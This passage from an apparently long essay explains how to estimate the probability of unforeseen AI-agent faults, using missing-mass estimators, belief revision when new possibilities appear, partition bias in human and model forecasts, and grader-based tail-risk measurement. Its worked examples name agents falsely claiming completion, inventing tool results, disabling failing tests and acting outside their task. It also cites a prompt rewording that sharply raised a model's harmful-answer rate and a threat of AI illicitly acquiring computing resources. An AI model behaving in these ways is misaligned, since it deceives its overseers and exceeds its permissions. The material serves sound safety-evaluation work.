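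This works because a case is new compared with the other N − 1 cases in the sample only if its kind appears exactly once. The proportion of such cases therefore estimates how often a case is new compared with N − 1 others. The forecaster wants to know how often a case would be new compared with N others, which is nearly the same when N is large. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes that the estimate's bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

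Suppose reviewers sort 200 misbehaving runs by type of fault. They find 120 false claims of completion, 50 invented tool results, 24 needless requests for confirmation and 3 actions outside the task. Of the other three runs, the agent printed a password in a public log in one, switched off a failing test in another, and made up a software licence in the third. Three kinds of fault therefore appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next misbehaving run shows a new kind is about 3/200, or 1.5%.

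Another team of reviewers might divide the three actions outside the task into changing a settings file, installing a package and sending a message. Six kinds would then have appeared once, and the estimate would double to 3%. Grouping the three odd runs as "other" would instead give an estimate of zero, and treating every differently worded transcript as a separate kind would give 100%.

Unlike the equal shares, these answers don't contradict one another, because they concern different events. If the agent next deletes a user's calendar, this is a new kind of fault for the second team but another "action outside the task" for the first. Any run that is new to the first team is also new to the second, so the second team should give the higher probability. But neither figure answers how likely the agent is to do something unforeseen until someone decides how different a fault must be to count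 as unforeseen.

The estimate also assumes that the cases are independent draws from an unchanging distribution, but an agent's users and tasks change. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* points out that most results about unseen outcomes concern only their total probability. To find the probability of one particular unseen fault, a forecaster would again have to list the unseen faults and divide the 1.5% among them.

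The estimated total for unseen outcomes may also be far from the truth. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* puts the worst-case expected squared error for N runs between 0.6080/N and 0.6179/N, so with 200 runs the typical error can be as large as about 5.5 percentage points. The error will often be smaller, but 5.5 points is large beside an estimate of 1.5%. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof by Mossel and Ohannessian that, without assumptions about the distribution, no estimator of the unseen total is guaranteed to become accurate in relative terms as the sample grows.

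The estimate also fails if all 10,000 runs were acceptable and count as one kind. No kind then appeared exactly once, so the estimated probability of a new kind is zero, and few people would release an agent on that basis.

### Adding a cell

When someone discovers a new fault, the forecaster has to find some probability for it. The earlier forecast gave 10% to misbehaviour, including 4% for false claims of completion and 2% for invented tool results. Suppose someone then points out that the agent might print passwords in public logs, and the forecaster decides to give this 2%.

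Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose taking the 2% from all the old cells in proportion. If A and B are old outcomes, P is the old probability and P⁺ the new one, then

P(A)/P(B) = P⁺(A)/P⁺(B).

A false claim of completion is still twice as likely as an invented tool result, at 3.92% against 1.96%. This rule adds a possibility and scales down the rest in proportion, the reverse of ordinary Bayesian learning, which rules out some possibilities and scales up the rest. It follows from the assumption that discovering a new outcome shouldn't change which of two bets a person prefers if the bets differ only in what they pay on the old outcomes. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) presents a later version in which a discovery can also rule out some old outcomes, and the ratios stay the same only among those that remain.

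The rule doesn't require giving the new fault 2%, because it doesn't fully determine the new probabilities, as Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) point out in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*. It also isn't obvious that the old ratios should stay the same. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson describe a person who sees their partner, supposedly working late, go into their best friend's house, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend suggests that the two may be planning a surprise birthday party, which the person had never considered. An affair now seems less likely relative to an ordinary warm friendship, although both possibilities were on the original list. Their ratio changed because the new possibility was evidence about them.

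One could keep the rule for cases where the new possibility has no bearing on the comparison between the old ones. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that this restriction still gives the wrong answer in some cases. She compares two examples:

- You are staying in a flat with Bob, who is a tenant, and his landlord. You hear singing in the shower and give each of them 1/2. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. You should remain equally confident in Bob and the landlord, so the probability that the singer is a tenant rises above 1/2.
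- You give a fair coin 1/2 for heads and 1/2 for tails, and believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Then you learn that some coins show Stonehenge there instead. Heads and tails should stay at 1/2, so the probability of a lion falls.

Both examples have the same formal structure, with two equally probable possibilities, one of which turns out to have a second variety. But the new possibility takes probability from both old ones in the flat example, and only from the lion in the coin example. No rule based only on the old probabilities can distinguish the two cases. Mahtani's explanation is that people already have attitudes towards possibilities they haven't consciously considered. A guest who had often stayed in Bob's small flat would be astonished to meet another tenant, while a first-time visitor to a large shared house would not.

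The coding agent could resemble either example. If the forecaster reached 10% by adding the rates of the four known faults, a fifth fault should raise the total, as another tenant did. If the 10% is the share of runs that users complained about for any reason, the new fault was probably already counted, like the Stonehenge coins among the tails. A third possibility is that graders had been marking runs with exposed passwords as acceptable.

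| Where the 2% comes from | Acceptable | Four old faults | All misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All old cells in proportion | 88.2% | 9.8% | 11.8% |
| The existing total for misbehaviour | 90% | 8% | 10% |
| Acceptable runs only | 88% | 10% | 12% |

The forecaster can choose among these by checking records for how the old figures arose and how graders handled the new fault before it had a name, since a theory of rational belief can't provide this information.

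Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is no general way to change one's beliefs as little as possible when new possibilities appear. *Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos, 2024) responds to Mahtani by separating two stages. A person first revises the set of possibilities and then extends their beliefs to it. This division seems helpful because the disagreement over the coin and the flat is largely about the first stage.

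De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* defends catch-alls and treats every discovery as splitting a possibility that was already there. On this view, a forecaster with 3% in "other misbehaviour" could move 2% to exposed passwords, leave 1% in the catch-all and change nothing else. But one more discovery like that would exhaust the catch-all, and the forecaster would have to take probability from other outcomes to refill it. Karni and Vierø (2016) also allow for future discoveries, by modelling people's beliefs about how likely they are to discover unknown consequences.

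### Events without precedent

These problems are worst when an event has never happened and could happen only once. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* argues that such events have no canonical probability, meaning one that stays stable across all reasonable scientific frameworks given the evidence. An asteroid impact does have a canonical probability, because astronomers agree on how asteroids move and each new observation narrows the estimate. According to the essay, human extinction caused by AI has none because people disagree about what mechanism would produce it.

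Suppose one account of AI gives a catastrophe a probability of 80% and another gives it 5%. A forecaster who favours the first account by nine to one arrives at 72.5%, and a forecaster who favours the second by nine to one arrives at 12.5%. If both accounts predict everything seen so far equally well, the observations don't change either forecaster's odds between the accounts, so both forecasts stay the same. For example, another year without a catastrophe doesn't bring the forecasts closer together if such a year was equally likely under both accounts.

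Which future is simplest depends on the forecaster's framework, so appealing to simplicity may not settle the disagreement. The essay compares each framework to a programming language in which some futures take less code to describe than others. Catastrophe is the simple outcome in a framework built around AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, while a stable society may be simpler in one built around human institutions. Some evidence could even drive the forecasters further apart. For example, they might react in opposite ways to a new model that finds many unknown security flaws. The essay still doesn't conclude that any number is as good as any other, because the amount of code needed to translate one framework into the other limits how far the forecasts can differ.

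A commenter objected that an event can be unprecedented and still predictable. If the inhabitants of a planet that no meteor has ever hit saw one the size of the Moon heading straight for them, they could use physics to work out what would happen. The commenter thinks that forecasts about AI are similar, because people on both sides support them with claims about algorithms, economics and politics, and there is plenty of evidence about all of these, more than enough for an ideal reasoner to outweigh any reasonable starting point. In the earlier example, evidence that was 100 times more likely on the second account than on the first would bring the two forecasts down to about 11% and 5%.

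Laplace recognised the value of indirect evidence when he applied the rule of succession to sunrises. He calculated that 5,000 years of sunrises gave odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day. He added that the odds were far greater for anyone who understood what regulates the days and seasons.

The essay's author replied that the meteor's mechanism isn't in dispute, and that even a lot of evidence is useless unless it favours one account over another. Even if one account has predicted events better so far, supporters of its rival can adopt the successful parts and keep their own view of the catastrophe.

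This reply shows that evidence can't eliminate every rival, but not that the rivals deserve equal weight. An account whose successful predictions all come from another account, with an unsupported claim about the future added, resembles the sceptic's hypothesis that a stable chance will suddenly drop to zero, which most people give very little weight. For AI, it is hard to say which side has added the unsupported claim. The commenter is probably right that present evidence bears on many steps in these arguments, such as whether training tends to produce systems that pursue unintended goals. How much it bears on the final event depends on how securely the remaining steps connect the evidence to that event.

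The essay's second argument concerns the definition of the event. If a catastrophe means the "permanent loss of humanity's potential", no finite record can confirm one, because people might recover after the record ends. Anyone who simulates possible futures has to stop each simulation at some point and decide whether it counts as a catastrophe. Two people who make these choices differently will compute probabilities for different events, and better evidence about AI won't make their answers agree.

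As a remedy, the essay proposes that rival forecasters agree on an earlier, observable event, such as an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million of computing resources. They would also have to agree in advance that seeing it should raise both their forecasts. They could then learn from how often such events occur and, until the first one, interpret the fact that none has occurred.

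## How much does the list of options change what people and language models forecast?

People's probabilities can depend on the options they see, even when they forecast by judgement and add no pseudo-counts. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s, and in 2026 several research groups tested whether language models' probabilities also change with the wording and grouping of the options.

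### Leaving branches off a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a system can fail. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied how people use one that shows why a car won't start. College students saw a tree with several named branches and one labelled "all other problems", and estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. One group saw six named branches, and two groups saw only three. The instructions warned everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

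Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the average answers:

| Branch | Full tree (93 people) | Short tree A (29 people) | Short tree B (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | not shown |
| Starting system | 19.5% | not shown | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | not shown | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | not shown |
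| Mischief | 5.1% | not shown | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| "All other problems" plus missing branches, from the full tree | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

Removing a branch should only move its share into "all other problems". People who saw tree A should therefore have given that category about 46.8%, but they gave it 14.0%. Most of the missing share went to the branches they could see, so the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

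In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. Someone with a short list of an AI system's faults might similarly underestimate how often it misbehaves overall. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when it was shown as two separate branches. Adding detail to the tree had only small effects.

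They repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. Based on the answers of the 13 mechanics who saw the full tree, "all other problems" on tree A should have received 44.1%. The 16 who saw tree A gave it 21.5%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people, which seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing branches' share into "all other problems", while students who saw the same tree moved 16%. But the groups of mechanics were small, and even they left out more than half of the missing share.

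Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for this effect. People may fail to think of causes that aren't on the tree (availability), be unsure which branch a cause belongs to and count it under a named one (ambiguity), or trust that whoever drew the tree included the important causes (credibility). If credibility is the reason, their answers are more reasonable than they look, because an expert's list is some evidence about what goes wrong. A list for a new AI system is weaker evidence, since the people who write it may have little experience of the system's faults.

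### One day or seven

In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) changed only the wording of a question, whereas fault trees change which causes people can see. They asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the next week, and others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. These are the same event, ignoring ties. But the first wording suggests two cases, Sunday hottest or not, which would each have a probability of 1/2 if split equally, while the second suggests seven cases, one for each day, which would each have a probability of 1/7.

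This study had 94 participants, who also answered similar questions about a sports league and the stock market. With the two-case wording, 19% of answers were 1/2 and 19% matched the equal share for the longer list. With the longer list in mind, 8% were 1/2 and 49% matched the equal share for the longer list.

The second wording might simply make people give lower probabilities for any event. Fox and Rottenstreich checked this by asking 42 people whether the hottest day would be a weekday. Thinking of seven days should raise this answer, because five of the seven are weekdays. The average rose from 61% to 72% with the second wording.

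In another of the studies, participants also had some evidence, which was part of a recommendation letter for one of 100 applicants to a company that would offer jobs to 10 of them. Their median probability that she would get an offer was 40% with the two-case wording and 23% with the wording that suggested comparing all the applicants. In a study of choices, 23% of people preferred a bet on one company's shares to a sure payment when the wording suggested two cases, compared with 11% when it suggested 30 companies.

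The longer list was clearly the better starting point in all these examples. There are seven days in a week, and 10% of the applicants would get an offer, so a forecaster who considers only "yes" and "no" ignores useful information. Nobody has a comparable list of a coding agent's faults.

### Starting from equal shares

We can write Fox and Clemen's explanation in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, that people start from equal shares and adjust too little, as a weighted average. Suppose the evidence supports a probability q for an event that covers m of the k cells on a list. The judge's answer is

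P = (1 − w) × q + w × m/k,

where w is the weight on equal shares. A judge with w = 0 uses only the evidence, and a judge with w = 1 ignores it.

Suppose the evidence supports 5% for misbehaviour by the coding agent, and w is 0.3. With two cells, the judge's answer is

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 50% = 18.5%.

With five cells, four of which are faults, it is

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 80% = 27.5%.

The judge starts at 80%, moves 70% of the way to 5%, and stops at 27.5%. Both answers are far too high, and the longer list makes the error worse. The effect would be less serious for a common event. If the evidence supported 60%, the same judge would say 57% with two cells and 66% with five.

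The weight of 0.3 is only an illustration. We can check whether it is realistic using a recent replication of Fox and Rottenstreich's experiments.

### Repeating the experiments

In 2024, Ding and Feldman recruited 603 Americans online for *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, after reviewers had accepted their study plan. They randomly assigned 300 people to the two-case wording and 303 to the wording that suggested a longer list. Everyone answered all the questions in random order.

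If both groups had the same evidence and used the partition that their wording suggested, the difference between their average answers equals w times the difference between the equal shares. The last column of this table gives the resulting estimate of w.

| Event | Equal share, two cases | Equal share, longer list | Average answer, two cases | Average answer, longer list | Estimated w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
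| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% | 14% | 31.9% | 26.7% | 0.15 |
| Michigan wins a scoring title among seven teams | 50% | 14% | 27.7% | 25.1% | 0.08 |
| IBM's shares rise most among 30 companies | 50% | 3% | 19.8% | 18.0% | 0.04 |
| The hottest day is a weekday | 50% | 71% | 56.8% | 66.9% | 0.47 |
| The applicant gets a job offer | 50% | 10% | 59.9% | 47.5% | 0.31 |

0.3 is within the range, but w isn't a constant that a developer could look up and subtract. Ding and Feldman found good evidence of an effect for the two weather questions and the job offer. Their two tests on the sports question gave conflicting results, and they found no reliable difference for IBM. The wording also didn't change people's choices between a bet on IBM and a sure payment. In fact, slightly more people took the bet with the longer list in mind, 23.8% compared with 21.0%.

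These estimates may understate how much people rely on equal shares. About a third of those who saw the two-case wording for Sunday still gave an answer within five percentage points of 1/7, presumably because they thought of the seven days on their own. Ding and Feldman also asked everyone for the probability that each event would not happen, which may have made both groups think of two cases. Unlike some participants in the original study, theirs couldn't win anything from the bet. Even so, the original experiments were small, and the replication is better evidence of the effect's usual size.

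### What equal shares don't explain

The fault-tree results are too large for the weighted average to explain. The full tree has seven cells, and tree A merges four of them into "all other problems". This cuts the equal share for those four from 4/7 to 1/4, or by 32 percentage points. With w = 0.3, the probability people give to these causes should fall by 0.3 × 32, or about 10 points, from 46.8% to about 37%. It actually fell by 33 points, to 14.0%, and on tree B it fell by 38 points. Even a weight of 1, which would mean people ignored all the evidence, could not produce either result.

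Something else must therefore affect how people read fault trees, and the obvious candidate is that they don't think of the missing causes. Conversely, *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* concludes that availability, ambiguity and people's guesses about what an experimenter wants can't fully explain partition dependence. Both effects are probably real. A list of AI faults could produce both, because leaving a fault off makes people forget it and dividing the remaining faults more finely gives them a larger share of the probability.

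Knowing more about the subject helps with both. In two of their five studies, Fox and Clemen found less bias among people who knew more about the subject. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found the same for fault trees, although knowledgeable people still didn't fully adjust for the missing branches. Training in probability doesn't fully protect against the bias. Fox and Clemen's last study found it even among leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes asking other people for probabilities. An AI developer's staff know a lot about their models, but they would most need help with faults that no earlier model has shown, and they may know little about those.

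### Can better questions remove the effect?

One remedy is to ask for a lower and an upper probability, which a person unsure how to divide the outcomes could set far enough apart to allow for several partitions, much as Walley's method does for data. Michael Smithson tested this in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* (2009). In two studies, people's lower and upper probabilities still depended on the partition. But when the question suggested a partition that conflicted with the correct one, some people widened their ranges to cover both. Ranges may therefore show that a forecaster is unsure which of two partitions to use, but they don't remove the bias.

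Clemen and Ulu propose a correction in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*. They also model a judgement as a mixture of evidence and equal shares, and they use a property of this model called interior additivity. It is easiest to see with yes-or-no questions about the coding agent. Suppose the evidence supports 95% for an acceptable run, 2% for a false claim of completion and 3% for all the other faults together. If w is 0.3, a forecaster would answer:

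- a false claim of completion: 16.4%
- one of the other faults: 17.1%
- any misbehaviour: 18.5%
- an acceptable run or a false claim: 82.9%

Each answer contains 15 percentage points from equal shares, so subtracting one answer from another removes them. Subtracting the answer for "a false claim" from the answer for "an acceptable run or a false claim" leaves 66.5 points for acceptable runs. Similarly, the other faults get 18.5 − 16.4 = 2.1 points, and false claims get 18.5 − 17.1 = 1.4 points. These three differences add up to 70 because the evidence has a weight of 0.7. Dividing each by 70 gives 95%, 3% and 2%, the probabilities the evidence supported.

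Clemen and Ulu report preliminary evidence that a method based on this property reduces partition dependence. But for rare faults, the method depends on small differences between much larger numbers. If the forecaster's probability for any misbehaviour had been one point higher, at 19.5%, the corrected probability would be 7.6% instead of 5%. Most people round their answers by more than one point. The correction also assumes that the forecaster thinks of two cells for every question.

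A forecaster's manager could instead ask about misbehaviour under two different partitions. Averaging the 18.5% and 27.5% from the earlier example gives 23%, which is no closer to the evidence than the two-cell answer. But if the weighted average describes the forecaster correctly, the two answers are enough to find both w and q:

w = (27.5 − 18.5)/(80 − 50) = 0.3, and q = (18.5 − 0.3 × 50)/0.7 = 5%.

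This estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the answers. If the five-cell answer had been 26%, q would be 8%, and if it had been 29%, q would be about 1.5%. Comparing the two answers seems more useful as a warning. A manager who gets very different answers under two partitions knows that the forecaster doesn't have a settled probability, even if nobody can work out what it should be. Different people would have to answer the two versions, or the same people after a delay, because someone who remembers the first answer may repeat it.

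Experts sometimes use different partitions, a problem Robert Bordley addresses in *Combining the Opinions of Experts Who Partition Events Differently*. Suppose one expert on the coding agent uses two cells and gives misbehaviour 18.5%, while another uses five and gives it 27.5%. They may appear to disagree about the agent even if they have the same evidence and the same tendency to start from equal shares. It would be worth asking each expert to use the other's list before averaging their forecasts.

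Asking the question in two stages can also help. The forecaster first estimates the probability of any misbehaviour, then divides it among the four faults. Adding a fifth fault then no longer raises the total. But the judge in the example would still say 18.5%, since "yes" and "no" start at 50% each. For rare events, giving the forecaster a past rate to start from is likely to help more than any rearrangement of the list.

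### Writing the options for a public forecast

On a forecasting platform or an expert panel, whoever writes the question usually chooses the options before anyone forecasts. Fox and Clemen found partition dependence for continuous quantities too, so numerical questions need the same care as lists of faults.

Suppose a panel has to forecast how many of an agent's first 100,000 runs will contain misbehaviour, and the options are fewer than 10, 10 to 99, 100 to 999, and 1,000 or more. If the evidence supports 10% for the highest range, a panellist with w = 0.3 would give it 14.5%. If the question writer split that range into three to get more detail about the worst outcomes, the same panellist would give the three parts a total of 22%. Someone who cares most about high rates has a good reason to ask for this detail, but asking for it raises the forecast probability of high rates.

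A question whose options are names needs a rule for what "other" means when the list changes. For example, a platform might ask which company will release the best coding agent next year, and list five companies and "other". A forecaster gives "other" 10%, and the platform later adds a sixth company. If "other" keeps its original meaning, the new company and the companies still unlisted have to share the 10%. If "other" means any company not currently on the list, the 10% now covers fewer companies, and the forecaster has to decide where the new company's probability comes from. A platform should state its rule before people forecast, because someone who correctly expected an unlisted winner might otherwise get no credit.

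The fault-tree experiments suggest that the probability given to "other" will often be too low at the start. The platform could ask people to name some unlisted companies before they give a probability, which might make those companies easier to remember. It would have to avoid displaying the names as separate options, because each might then get its own share of the probability.

### Do language models' forecasts add up?

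Developers can also ask language models for forecasts. A model can answer thousands of versions of a question in separate sessions, so researchers can check whether its answers are consistent without earlier answers affecting later ones.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They showed each model 60 days of a company's share returns and asked about the next day's return, which they divided into four ranges. Four ranges can form 14 events, excluding the impossible one and the certain one. The researchers asked about each event in a separate session, for 100 combinations of company and date.

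They treated the model's probabilities as betting odds and calculated the largest profit that someone could guarantee by betting at those odds. A set of bets that wins whatever happens is called a Dutch book, and one exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent. In one case, a model gave 40.00% to a return between −1 and 0 (in units of the share's usual variation), 38.33% to a return between 0 and 1, and 81.67% to a return between −1 and 1. The two parts sum to only 78.33%, so someone could buy bets on the parts, sell a bet on the whole, and make about 1.1 cents for every dollar staked.

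This guaranteed profit also measures how incoherent the probabilities are. A profit of 1.1 cents per dollar means at least one answer would have to change by 1.1 percentage points to make them coherent. The average was 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence, although the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

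Andrews and Sarkar then tried different ways of asking GPT-OSS-120B. Asking about all 14 events together made its answers almost perfectly coherent. Averaging repeated answers helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were the same every time. Adding a note in which the user said "my gut says the probability is around 70%" made the answers much less coherent. The model saw the same note for an event and for its opposite, so if the note pulled both answers towards 70%, they would sum to more than 100%. Equal shares could cause a similar problem if a model started from 50% for every separate question.

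Showing the model the whole list makes its answers add up, but that isn't evidence that another list would give the same answers. The human judge who gave misbehaviour 27.5% over five cells was coherent, since the five probabilities summed to 100%. Testing for partition dependence requires changing the list and asking about the same event again. Andrews and Sarkar also studied only share returns, and tried their different ways of asking on only one model.

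### Splitting and merging options for a model

Li, He and Li (2026) came closer to this test in *Beyond Calibration*. They used 160 items, each with exactly one correct label out of three. For example, a sentence might support another sentence, contradict it, or do neither. They asked the model about each label separately as a yes-or-no question, then asked it to divide its probability among all three.

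They tested Jev, a model that gives probabilities instead of written answers. Its two probabilities for the same label differed by about 9 percentage points. The probabilities from its three yes-or-no answers summed to 114% on average, or 38% per label instead of the correct 33.3%. A weight of 0.28 on equal shares, which are 50% for a yes-or-no question, would explain this average. But the same weight would lower the average probability for "the label is not X" from 66.7% to 62%, and Jev's average was about 67%. Jev therefore seems biased toward accepting statements about single labels rather than toward equal shares.

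An open language model, Qwen3.8-27B, made different errors. When Li and colleagues derived its probabilities from how likely its next word was to be "yes" or "no", it rejected both a statement and its opposite in 196 of 480 pairs. When they asked it to write down a probability instead, its answers for the two statements summed to slightly more than 100% on average. How researchers get a probability from the model can matter as much as the options.

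Support theory, a psychological theory of how people judge probability, predicts that people will think an event more likely if someone lists its parts. Li and colleagues tested for this effect by comparing "not X" with "either Y or Z", and found it in neither system. The result is only mildly reassuring because every question also defined all three labels, so Y and Z appeared in the prompt even when the question asked only about "not X". People who saw the short fault trees had no such reminder.

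*When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) found that models choosing among options after looking at an image may give a merged option less probability than one of its parts. Starting from equal shares can't cause this error, because merging two of five options leaves four, which raises the equal share from 1/5 to 1/4. The models must be responding to something else, perhaps the word "or".

One repair is to ask about the original options and add their probabilities, which improved accuracy and calibration in the tests. But the software first has to identify which options someone has merged. It recovered the parts of all 3,427 merged options that used the wording "X or Y". When the wording changed, it recovered none until the researchers wrote new rules. It did not cover options such as "left half", which don't name their parts. "Misbehaviour" would pose the same difficulty, because it names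 none of the faults it covers.

Splitting the cases into groups, instead of splitting the outcomes, can improve a model's estimates. *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* describes experiments in which researchers repeatedly split a population into smaller groups, asked models about each group, and averaged the answers, weighted by group size. The combined estimates changed with the number of groups, although they should have stayed the same. In a detailed study where models answered on behalf of different kinds of people, the combined answers often matched human data better than a direct estimate for the whole population. The models seemed to contain information about the smaller groups that wasn't used in the direct estimate.

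A forecaster could try this with the coding agent. Suppose 80% of its runs are routine tasks and 20% are unusual ones, and a model forecasts a 2% chance of misbehaviour on routine tasks and a 12% chance on unusual ones. The combined probability is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%. If the model gives 10% when asked directly for the overall probability, at least one of its answers must be wrong, but the arithmetic doesn't show which.

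Some researchers want to use training to remove this disagreement. *Latent Coherence* (2026) discusses Scientist AI, which the research organisation LawZero proposed as a system that would estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. It could answer a question directly or by averaging over possible explanations, and its training would penalise inconsistent probabilities. If the training worked, both methods would give the same answer, however someone divided the question.

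## How are categories of AI behaviour drawn up, and do forecasts on them hold?

Someone who asks a language model to forecast share prices has to supply the possible outcomes. Forecasting what the model itself will write is easier in one respect, because the model already assigns a probability to every text it could produce. But people still have to decide which prompts to consider and which texts count as the same behaviour.

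### A probability for every text

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far, and the software draws one of them at random. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text:

P(text | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × ...

Suppose the coding agent is about to report on its work. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to "All" as the first token, 0.8 to "tests" after that, 0.9 to "passed" next, and 0.5 to stopping there. The probability that its whole report is "All tests passed" is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 18%.

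The finest partition of the output treats each possible text as a separate outcome. Giving these texts equal probabilities made gibberish practically certain, but equal probabilities are unnecessary when the model assigns each text its own. The probability of a false claim, for example, is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that make it. A forecaster can't add up 10⁵⁰ texts, but can estimate the sum by having the agent write 1,000 reports from the same prompt and counting how many make the claim. Splitting this group of texts or merging it with another doesn't change the group's total probability.

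These probabilities depend on how the software selects tokens. Developers can make unlikely tokens rarer, or have the software always take the most likely token, in which case one text has a probability of 1. The model also gives probabilities only for its own tokens, not for the test results or user replies that a coding agent's next step may depend on.

### Grouping texts by meaning

Suppose the agent writes ten reports on the same task, each worded differently. In six it says that the tests passed, in three that they failed, and in one that it didn't run them. If every wording is a separate outcome, there are ten outcomes that each occurred once. Grouping the reports by meaning leaves three outcomes, with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%.

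Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary after this kind of grouping. The usual method is to sample several answers to one question and have a model compare them in pairs. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other. If the groups have shares p₁ to pₙ, the entropy is

−(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + ... + pₙ log₂ pₙ).

The entropy of the ten reports is 3.3 bits when each wording counts as a separate outcome and 1.3 bits when reports with the same meaning are grouped together. High entropy over meanings suggests that the answers may be made up, since a model that has learned the answer should usually give the same one in different words. Grouping the reports only by whether they claim success lowers the entropy further, to 0.97 bits. The probability that a report claims success is 60% under all three groupings.

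Deciding whether two texts mean the same thing can be hard. "All 40 tests passed" implies "The tests passed", but not the reverse, so a strict rule that requires each text to imply the other would separate two reports that most users would treat alike. A looser rule might match report A with B and B with C, but not A with C. The groups could then depend on the order in which the software compares the reports.

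For questions with short answers, comparing only the answers avoids most of this. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) ran a reasoning model ten times on each prompt and treated two runs as the same if their final answers matched, even if the preceding text differed. They then trained another model to read a single run and forecast how often the other runs would give the same answer. By their measure, each report of success among the ten reports would score 5/9, because five of the other nine agree with it. If the outcomes were exact wordings, every report would score zero. They also excluded runs from which they couldn't extract an answer, so their scores cover only runs with a recognisable answer, and a model that often failed to finish could still look consistent.

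Grouping reports by meaning can't separate true ones from false ones. "All tests passed" means the same thing whether the agent ran the tests or invented the result. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence from outside the report.

### Grouping texts with a grader

A grader can sort an agent's behaviour into categories if it is given the prompt and a record of what the agent did. The grader is a classifier, and its labels are the cells of the partition. If it is a language model, its instructions and any mistakes it makes in following them define the cells in practice.

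Some graders give scores, so researchers have to choose a cut-off. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a judge that scored responses to harmful requests at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they counted 0.75 and above as harmful. A cut-off of 0.5 would have moved some responses into the harmful cell without any change in the model. In their tests for flattery and made-up facts, a response counted only if it scored at least 50 out of 100 for both the fault and coherence, so they did not count incoherent flattery.

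A grader's mistakes distort the measured rate most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 10 responses in 100,000 contain an invented tool result. A grader that catches nine of them but wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the other responses would report about 19 per 100,000, nearly twice the true rate, and more than half of those would be false alarms. If the true rate were 1,000 per 100,000, the same grader would report about 910, which is about 9% too low.

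Splitting a category can increase false alarms. If four graders each wrongly flag 1 response in 10,000, they produce up to 40 false alarms per 100,000 responses, compared with 10 for a single grader with the same error rate. Each new category adds false alarms, much as each new cell adds a pseudo-count, but the proportion of false alarms stays the same as the data grow, while the effect of a pseudo-count shrinks.

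### Choosing the prompts

Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of a harmful response to each prompt separately. They gave five fairly small open models 313 harmful requests. When the software always chose the most likely token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of the requests.

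Drawing 10,000 responses per request is expensive. To need fewer, Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal signals so that it misbehaved more often, then gave each of its responses a weight:

weight = (probability under the original model) ÷ (probability under the altered model).

If the altered model is 10,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful text, each appearance of that text counts as 1/10,000 of a harmful response. Researchers can correct for the alteration this way because they can compute the probability of each text under both models. With this correction, 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

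Small changes to a prompt can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had one model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. When a request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4 had a probability of about 1 in a million of answering it harmfully. The rewording most likely to produce a harmful answer asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread", and its probability was 19%, roughly 200,000 times higher. A forecast for "requests about spreading xenophobia" therefore depends heavily on how often users choose each wording.

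Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, dealt with this by generating prompts from a distribution they had specified exactly. Each prompt was a random string of tokens drawn from another model's vocabulary. They then estimated how often the target model's response would exceed a chosen length or degree of repetition. The estimates varied substantially with the target model and the model that supplied the vocabulary. Anyone can repeat the measurement and use it to compare models. However, few users type random strings of tokens, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the estimates as rates in ordinary use.

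### Forecasting behaviour that tests have not shown

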